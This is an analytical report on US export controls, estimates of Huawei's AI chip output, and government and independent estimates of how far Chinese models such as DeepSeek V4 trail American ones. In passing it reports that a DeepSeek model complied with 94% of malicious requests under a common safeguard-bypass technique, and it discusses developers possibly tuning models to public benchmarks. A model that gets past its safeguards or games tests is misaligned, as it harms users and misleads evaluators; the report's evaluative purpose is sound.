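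Amodei took DeepSeek's mix of chips as a sign that the controls were working, since the company would otherwise have bought only H100s. The mix is reasonable evidence that the controls changed what DeepSeek bought, but it does not show how much they delayed its models. Amodei also wanted to ban sales of the H20, which became the next major dispute.

### RAND's case for total compute

In a May 2025 commentary, RAND argued that comparing the two countries' best models was the wrong test of export controls, because a country with 12% of the world's AI compute can still train one excellent model. But it cannot run as many experiments, support as many leading companies or serve as many users as a country with 77%.

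RAND compared AI systems to remote employees, whose number depends on how many chips a country has to run them. The United States could run between six and ten times as many as China, based on RAND's two figures for the compute ratio. This assumes that both countries get equally good work out of each chip, and V3 was evidence that Chinese engineers might get more. The benefit also depends on American businesses finding work for the systems.

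This argument changes what would count as failure. If the controls are meant to limit China's total compute, R1 is weak evidence of whether they work, and analysts need a good estimate of that total, which they did not have in 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compared its database of large AI clusters with a market research firm's total for China and found that the database covered only 10 to 20% of Chinese computing performance. A total scaled up from such a sample can vary by a factor of two.

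RAND also thought the controls might matter more as training runs grew. Matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips might require 300,000 of Huawei's best chips, which would use more energy and be harder to coordinate.

### CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published the US government's own comparison. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reported that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The table gives some of the scores CAISI later published in *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

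| Test | Best American model | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 73.5 (GPT-5) | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting software flaws) | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 (GPT-5) | 77.6 | 58.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 (GPT-5) | 79.3 | 72.6 |
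| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 90.2 (Opus 4) | 89.0 | 87.5 |

The gap ranged from about one point in general knowledge to more than 30 in hacking. The table uses only the best American score on each test, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek's V3.1 beat Opus 4 by 11 points on OTIS-AIME and narrowly on GPQA.

CAISI's score for R1 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, was about half the 49.2% that DeepSeek had reported, although their scores on graduate-level science were close. Software repair scores can vary greatly with the program that lets the model read and edit files, which science questions don't require. DeepSeek's claim that R1 matched o1 at repairing software therefore held only for a particular set-up.

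CAISI also challenged DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap. One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. This compares what the models cost to use, so it doesn't show how much DeepSeek spent on training.

Other findings concerned security and censorship. R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. These findings give businesses reason to be careful about using DeepSeek, but they do not measure how far behind China is.

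Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as a victory, saying "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His department includes both CAISI and BIS, so it was assessing a competition that its own export controls were meant to influence. CAISI's researchers more cautiously described their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

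"Far behind" describes the hacking scores well but the general-knowledge scores poorly. The announcement did not express the gaps in months. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* did so in 2026, when it estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. Lutnick also left out how fast DeepSeek was improving. Its scores on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified both more than doubled between R1 in January 2025 and V3.1 in August.

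## Estimates of Huawei's chip output and the decisions to sell the H20 and H200

Between April and December 2025, the US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, allowed them again, and then agreed to sales of the much faster H200. Much of the argument was about whether Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could soon meet Chinese demand. If it could, refusing to sell would cost Nvidia money and achieve little; otherwise, American chips would give Chinese developers compute they could not get at home. Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei made in 2025 range from 200,000 to 800,000.

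### How analysts estimate Huawei's output

Analysts estimate Huawei's production of Ascend AI chips from the supply of parts. Each chip needs logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) and memory, preferably high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Analysts work out how many chips the supply of each part would allow and take the lower number.

For the dies, suppose SMIC gives Huawei 10,000 wafers a month. That is a sixth of the 60,000 that SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to be able to process at 7 nanometres or below in 2026. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, the size that Epoch AI gives for those in Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950. Each Ascend 950 uses two. If 35% of the dies work, and 80% of the chips survive packaging (the step that joins dies and memory), Huawei can make about 2.35 million chips a year:

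10,000 × 12 × 140 × 0.35 ÷ 2 × 0.8 = 2,352,000

The yield of 35% comes from an illustrative calculation by Epoch AI. If 70% of Huawei's small phone processors work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. The same calculation gives about 35% for dies half that size. Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, had dies of about 665 square millimetres, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably used smaller dies in the newer chip to improve the yield.

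Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei has enough Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 240,000 chips and enough stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM for another 510,000. Huawei also plans 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory that China makes in large quantities. The table shows yearly chip output at different yields, assuming 10,000 wafers a month.

| Share of dies that work | Chinese HBM only | All HBM | All HBM plus slower memory |
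|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 240,000 | 670,000 | 670,000 |
| 20% | 240,000 | 750,000 | 1.34 million |
| 35% | 240,000 | 750,000 | 1.5 million |
| 50% | 240,000 | 750,000 | 1.5 million |

Even if Huawei had all the memory, a yield above about 22% would not increase its chip output, because it would run out of memory before it ran out of dies. An estimate based only on SMIC's wafers could therefore be several times too high.

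The table treats every chip as a 950 with newly made dies, but Huawei also had a stock of foreign-made dies. TSMC made 2.9 million dies that reached Huawei despite the export controls. By SemiAnalysis's count, that was enough for 800,000 of the older 910B chips and 1.05 million 910Cs.

The stock of foreign memory is harder to estimate. Chinese companies bought about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM before the American controls of December 2024 took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei and subtracts what Huawei had used by the end of 2025, which leaves enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. A share of 70% would leave enough for only 150,000, and a share of 90% would leave enough for 410,000. A ten-point error in the packaging yield would change the estimate by the same amount.

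Finally, analysts multiply the number of chips by the performance of each. Epoch AI converts Huawei's 1.5 million chips into 880,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.6 each. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s, or about 3.9 each. Huawei would therefore make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but provide less than 4% as much computing power.

That comparison uses peak speeds, and Huawei's chips probably do less in practice because its software is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which matters more when a model is generating output. The Ascend 950DT, the version with HBM, may offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

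### From 200,000 chips to 1.5 million

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House subcommittee that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published that December, Chris McGuire compared this figure with a range of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. McGuire had worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, so he was defending controls from an administration he had served.

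McGuire made a median forecast and a deliberately generous one, which assumed twice as many Huawei chips in each year.

| Estimate | Year of output | Huawei AI chips | Share of Nvidia's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, June 2025 | 2025 | 200,000 at most | not given |
| McGuire, December 2025, median | 2026 | 1 million | under 3% |
| McGuire, December 2025, median | 2027 | 2 million | 1% |
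| McGuire, December 2025, generous | 2025 | 800,000 | 5% |
| McGuire, December 2025, generous | 2026 | 2 million | 4% |
| McGuire, December 2025, generous | 2027 | 4 million | 2% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2025 | 800,000 | not given |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2026 | 1.5 million | under 4% |

The 4% and 2% figures are repeated most often, usually without their assumptions. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) presents them as what Huawei "will produce". McGuire's central figures were lower, so the paper makes Huawei look slightly stronger than he thought, which does not help Anthropic's case for tighter controls.

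Epoch AI's later estimate for 2025 matches McGuire's generous case. If Epoch is right, the Commerce Department's estimate was too low by a factor of four or more. The department may have counted only chips that Chinese factories could make without foreign parts. Engineers who took apart a 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and such a count would exclude chips like that one.

Huawei's share of compute is more certain than its number of chips. McGuire's two cases for 2026 differ by a million chips, but in both Huawei produces less than 5% as much compute as Nvidia, because Nvidia makes many more chips and each is much faster. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose figures David Feith cites in a piece for the Hudson Institute, estimates 1 to 2% for 2026, but it compares Huawei with all American production rather than with Nvidia alone.

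Whether Huawei is catching up with Nvidia depends on whether an analyst counts stockpiled foreign parts. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output using only Chinese-made HBM to rise from about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 1% in 2028. But Huawei's actual output in 2026 is nearly 4% of Nvidia's, because it also uses foreign parts and slower memory. That percentage could fall as the foreign parts run out, even while China's own memory production grows quickly.

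### Blocking and unblocking the H20

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 export limits. Officials cited the risk that buyers would use the chip in a Chinese supercomputer, a reason that did not depend on Huawei's output. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and parts it could no longer use.

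In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August the administration agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. He also argued that selling China chips much less capable than the best would keep its developers dependent on American technology.

Kessler had given his low estimate of Huawei's output, 200,000 chips, only a month before. If American chip sales help China more when Huawei is weak, that estimate was a reason to keep the ban. But it also supported Lutnick's argument for selling, since American companies can keep Chinese customers more easily when Huawei has few chips to offer.

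Lutnick's plan also depended on Beijing letting Chinese companies buy the chips. Beijing summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. McGuire judged this "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, because China was so short of compute.

### The H200 and the estimates behind it

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. According to its published plans, Huawei would not have a chip better than the H200 until the end of 2027.

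Bloomberg reported that White House officials had concluded that Huawei could make a few million 910Cs in 2026, many times the official estimate for 2025. The officials had also found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend chips, performed similarly to an Nvidia system with 72 of that company's best chips. On that view, Chinese companies would soon have a good alternative to Nvidia, and a ban would mainly give Huawei the market. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for the sales for months. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as saying that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

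The comparison of systems shows what Huawei's engineers can build but not how many systems the company can supply. Even in McGuire's generous case, Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable systems. The forecast of a few million chips was closer to later estimates than the figure of 200,000 was, but half of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects have the slower memory.

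Opponents of the sale relied on estimates that Huawei was weak. Six days before Trump's announcement, Tarun Chhabra urged senators to resist H200 exports in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra 2025). Chhabra is head of national security at Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies that would use the chips. He told the senators that American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that companies made more of them, "likely by two orders of magnitude". The claim about numbers is hard to support, because Nvidia's 4.5 million chips in 2025 were about 22 times the official estimate for Huawei. Multiplying by the fourfold difference in quality gives about 90, so a hundredfold gap fits total compute better than the number of chips.

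McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more compute that year than its own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. Three million H200s would also equal about three and a half times Epoch AI's later estimate of Huawei's total 2026 output.

The US government attached conditions that made sales on that scale unlikely. In January 2026 BIS began to review H200 applications individually instead of refusing them by default. It capped exports of each product at half the volume sold to American customers and required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips. The government also collected a 25% tariff on the chips when they passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan. It approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI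 chips to China* (2026). According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), each company could buy up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. At that limit, the ten companies could buy one million chips in total, a third of the number McGuire had assumed.

### How many H200s reached China

Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by 11 November 2026, eleven months after Trump's announcement. An H200 counts as one H100 by peak speed, so these chips amounted to less than 5% of the compute Huawei was expected to produce in 2026.

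Official and company statements also suggest that few H200s have reached China. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August, deliveries to China were still under 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026).

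By then the main obstacle was China's government, which required import licences and granted few of them, although the country's technology companies wanted the chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter, who said in early November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

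The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, which would be $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, far below their price. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stock as sold, or the two people overestimated it. If the figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong equalled about two-thirds of Huawei's expected output for the year.

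On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason. The day before, BIS had issued its rule on renting chips abroad.

Beijing's restrictions weaken arguments on both sides. McGuire had thought that China was refusing the H20 to obtain something better, but it then restricted the H200 too. China may have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, though accepting 600,000 H200s in the meantime would have done little to weaken its bargaining position. The restrictions also undercut Lutnick's hope of keeping China dependent, because Beijing saw the dependence as a danger. Chhabra had predicted this, telling senators that the only "addiction" the Chinese government would accept was other countries' addiction to Chinese technology.

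The H200 decision therefore added little compute inside China in its first year, partly because China let in far fewer chips than American officials approved.

### When China could supply itself

Forecasts differ partly because "self-sufficiency" has several meanings. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply 86% of China's AI chip market in 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. That figure is a share of what Chinese customers buy, so Beijing could raise it to 100% immediately by banning foreign chips, even though Chinese developers would then have less compute.

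The AI Futures Project has also estimated when China could make enough chips to compete at the frontier. It expects China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States keeps enforcing its export controls poorly. Strict enforcement of controls that covered more equipment and components could delay this until the late 2030s. The project's essay on the subject was in its online archive by June 2026, but the data are from 2024 and 2025. The project expects the decisive period for AI to be 2027 and 2028, so either date would be too late for China. It acknowledges that China will be in a strong position if AI progresses more slowly.

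Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to catch Nvidia by 2030. In its most optimistic case, China makes 18 times as much HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but several times the 2.7 million H100-equivalents that a ChinaTalk analyst estimated for China's entire stock. China could therefore have enough domestically made compute for a great deal of frontier research while remaining far behind the United States.

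Analysts disagree most about the memory part of these forecasts. *Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, puts China one generation behind and forecasts that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will ship the equivalent of South Korea's 2024 product in 2026. Epoch AI puts China two generations behind. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume in late November 2026, although Huawei was selling chips with HBM whose maker it would not name. Being able to make HBM in small batches does not mean CXMT can supply enough for a million chips, just as SMIC's first 7-nanometre chip did not mean SMIC could make a million of them.

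### Whether controls hasten that date

Chip sellers and Chinese officials often argue that export controls speed up China's own chip industry. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes an analyst who expects a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up companies' switch to domestic chips. The newspaper has an interest in persuading Washington that controls backfire, but the mechanism is plausible. Developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips have to use Huawei's, and they find faults in its software. Huawei can fix these faults and use what it learns in its next design. Nvidia improved its own software in much the same way, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei could too, though the process has barely begun.

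Controls can also redirect engineering effort. Because SMIC cannot buy the machines to make smaller transistors, Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic, starting with phone chips in 2026 and reaching its AI chips in 2030. American rules do not cover most of the machines needed for stacking. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Nvidia expects to stack its chips in 2028, using much denser layers, so Huawei's plan would not close the gap by itself.

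Anthropic answers that China was already trying to replace foreign chips. China's Made in China 2025 strategy and national chip fund began years before the 2022 controls, much as its Sunway processor predated the US refusal to allow sales of Intel's processors. The H200 provides stronger evidence, because Beijing kept favouring domestic chips after Washington relaxed its ban. If China's government pursues independence whether or not it can buy American chips, selling them does little to slow that effort.

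The effect also depends on what the United States restricts. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei customers, but Huawei already has more than it can serve. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company moved up its next training chip by three quarters while admitting that supply could not keep up with demand. More orders would not get Huawei more memory that year, though the prospect of a protected market could encourage Chinese companies to build more factories. Limits on chipmaking machines and HBM directly restrict what Huawei is short of. They also give Chinese suppliers a reason to develop replacements, but the suppliers must do so without the best foreign tools.

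For the next few years, the controls probably delay China's self-sufficiency more than they hasten it. That could change once CXMT can make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities. Huawei would then have chips to spare, and customers that Washington stops from buying Nvidia's chips could buy Huawei's instead.

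## The US government's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4

Estimates of chip supply don't show how good a model Chinese developers can build with the chips they have. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In the evaluation, which NIST published on 1 May 2026, CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months.

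### Turning test results into one score

CAISI adapted its method from item response theory, which examiners use to work out from one set of answers both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance p of solving the task is a logistic function of the difference:

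p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. That chance approaches 100% as capability rises above difficulty and zero as it falls below. CAISI estimated the capabilities and difficulties that best fit results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

On CAISI's published scale, every 200 points triples a model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 has about 12 times V4's odds on any given task (3^(460/200) ≈ 12). If V4 has a 10% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 57% chance. If V4 has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 has a 92% chance. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the ratio could plausibly be from 10 to 16.

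Average test scores make the gap look smaller because GPT-5.5 can't gain much on tasks that V4 already solves nearly every time. Suppose V4 has a 10% chance of solving each task in half of a test and a 90% chance of solving each task in the other half, so it scores 50% overall. With 12 times V4's odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would solve 57% of the hard half and 99% of the easy half, and score 78% overall.

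CAISI weighted five domains equally: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It also weighted the tests within each domain equally. V4's score included three mathematics tests but only one cyber test and one abstract reasoning test, so the cyber and abstract reasoning tests each affected the score more than any single mathematics test.

### Why 460 points is only eight months

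To convert scores into a lag, CAISI plotted them against release dates and fitted a straight line for each country. It used only models that had beaten every earlier model from the same country, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which describes the method more fully. The lag is the time between the American line reaching a score and the Chinese line reaching it. CAISI also looked for the American model closest to V4 and found that it was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, about eight months before V4.

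A twelvefold difference in odds corresponds to a lag of only eight months because American models were improving quickly. If GPT-5 scored about the same as V4, the best American score rose by roughly 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month. At that rate, the odds triple in less than four months. If American models had improved half as fast, the same 460-point gap would have meant a lag of about 17 months.

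Comparing V4 with its closest American match also doesn't measure how far ahead the newest American model is. About 260 of the 460 points separate GPT-5.5 from Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out only eleven weeks earlier. If GPT-5.5 had scored 1,500, V4 would still have matched GPT-5, and this method would still have produced a lag of eight months.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) calls this a backward-looking gap. A forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, is harder to estimate because it depends on future progress. In *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, the blogger tomwong001 reads CAISI's chart as putting DeepSeek's R1 at about 150 points in January 2025. On that reading, Chinese models gained about 43 points a month from R1 to V4. At that pace, they would need nearly 11 months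 from V4's release to reach GPT-5.5's score.

### How three tests produced most of the lag

In its technical report, DeepSeek presented V4 as about equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's scores support that claim on six tests and contradict it on three.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
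| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience (expert-level science) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
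| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 |

On the first three tests, V4 averages 41%, compared with 56% for Opus 4.6, and trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 35 percentage points. On the last six, V4 averages 88%, compared with 87% for Opus 4.6, and trails GPT-5.5 by an average of four points.

One explanation is that DeepSeek tuned V4 to well-known public tests. The two software tests fit this. V4 trails Opus 4.6 by five points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and by 16 on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles are also held out from developers. But V4 did just as badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public, so tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Several other tests had also become too easy to separate the models. All three scored at least 92% on every mathematics test, so even a much better model could have gained only a few points.

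The hacking result is also less certain than it looks, because CAISI gave V4 only some of the 285 puzzles and used its statistical model to estimate the rest of the score.

Public rankings suggested a much smaller gap than CAISI estimated. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one on public leaderboards. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record.

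A small percentage gap between scores can represent many months of progress. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro's 159.4. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 126, which is only 21% below GPT-5.5 Pro despite the three years of American progress between them.

Changing the test can also widen the gap on a single index. The testing company Artificial Analysis put the best Chinese model four points behind the best American one in January 2026 and 18 points behind on 8 December, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Part of the change came from a new version of the index, which raised the weight of non-public questions to 60%, and part came from new American models. In little more than a month, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18.

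The analyst scaling01 calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 lagged by 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's. scaling01 preferred Epoch's index, which estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Artificial Analysis sets its weights by hand, and at the time gave 58% of the weight to agent work and short coding problems.

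### Private tests and the cost comparison

A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* thought the likely explanation was that DeepSeek had tuned V4 to public tests, but also offered a less charitable reading, that "US models do best on benchmarks that only the US government can run". The commenter added that an evaluator can skew the results by overlooking faults in how some models run, and that a Chinese evaluator might reach the opposite conclusion.

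The complaint is reasonable to consider, since CAISI belongs to the department that writes the export controls. But of the three tests where V4 did worst, only PortBench is the government's own. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, controls the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and the hacking puzzles come from a platform that Arizona State University developed. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on all three, so PortBench was not an outlier.

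CAISI also states that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose any based on results. If so, it did not run many tests and publish only those on which V4 did worst. The original choice could still have been biased, since CAISI could have known from earlier evaluations that Chinese models were weak at hacking. Outsiders also cannot check PortBench, a drawback of all private tests, because publishing the tasks would let developers train on them.

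CAISI ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond. But, as with R1 the year before, matching a score on science questions is weak evidence that the set-up also suited tests such as PortBench and the hacking puzzles, in which a model has to run commands and edit files. Set-up can matter even on simpler tests. When CAISI tested another Chinese model in July, a prompt supplied by the developer changed the model's mathematics scores by 5 to 10%.

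The cost comparison depends even more on CAISI's choices. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper on five of the seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. The year before, CAISI had found DeepSeek's models more expensive than a comparable American one.

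CAISI excluded models with much higher prices, so its comparison could not show a large saving from using V4. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead compared V4 with Opus 4.5, which had similar hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, on tasks both models solved reliably, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. CAISI's comparison is more useful to a customer looking for the cheapest adequate model, and AISI's to someone estimating what an attacker saves by using V4 instead of Opus 4.5.

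CAISI also excluded its two held-out tests from the cost comparison for technical reasons and counted only tasks that both models solved. The comparison therefore doesn't cover the hardest tasks, where a weaker model might need many expensive attempts.

### GLM-5.2 and a shorter lag

In July 2026 CAISI applied the same method to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, had released on 16 June. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months or less. DeepSeek's figure for its own model had also been much smaller than the government's.

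The drop in the estimated lag from eight months to six may partly reflect a change in the tests. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 include no test of abstract reasoning, where V4 had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points. Without that domain, V4's estimated lag would probably have been shorter too. GLM-5.2, the newer model, did no better than V4 on PortBench, which CAISI used both times (42% against 44%).

CAISI also fitted a separate model to the cyber tests alone. On those, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

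### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI had estimated that Chinese models had trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023. It later compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. The best open-weight models in Epoch's data for early 2026 came from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, so the comparison was close to one between China and the United States.

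For each day in that period, they took the best open-weight model so far and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test this, they recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores. They counted the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with an older frontier model if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these runs.

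That rule favors the open-weight model. If its best estimate has to be higher than the older model's, the average lag is six months instead of four. The average gap was eight index points, and Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, the gap equals about seven months of progress, which is closer to six months than to four.

CAISI measured the lag on release day when it matched V4 to GPT-5. Averaging the lag over days also produces a longer estimate than measuring it on release day. If a developer releases an open model that is four months behind and nobody releases a better open one for three months, the lag grows from four months to seven and averages five and a half over that period.

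Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and leading American companies don't always release their best models. Epoch's index relies on public results, which helps explain why its estimate of four to six months is shorter than CAISI's eight.

### The British cyber estimates and Kimi K3

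Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. Cyber defenders can therefore use the lag between open and closed models to estimate how long they have before attackers can use today's frontier abilities without restrictions.

In July 2026 AISI put this lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to break into step by step.

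| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step range | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32-step range | none; below Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | three new ranges | Mythos 5 | about 4 months |

The headline figure of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2 better than V4. On the 32-step range, V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, placed V4 between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on the short tasks, which would make its lag five to eight months. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models.

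AISI treated its cyber range results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. A model can stall because it cannot carry out a particular attack or because it loses track of a long plan, and the results don't show which. AISI had also made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

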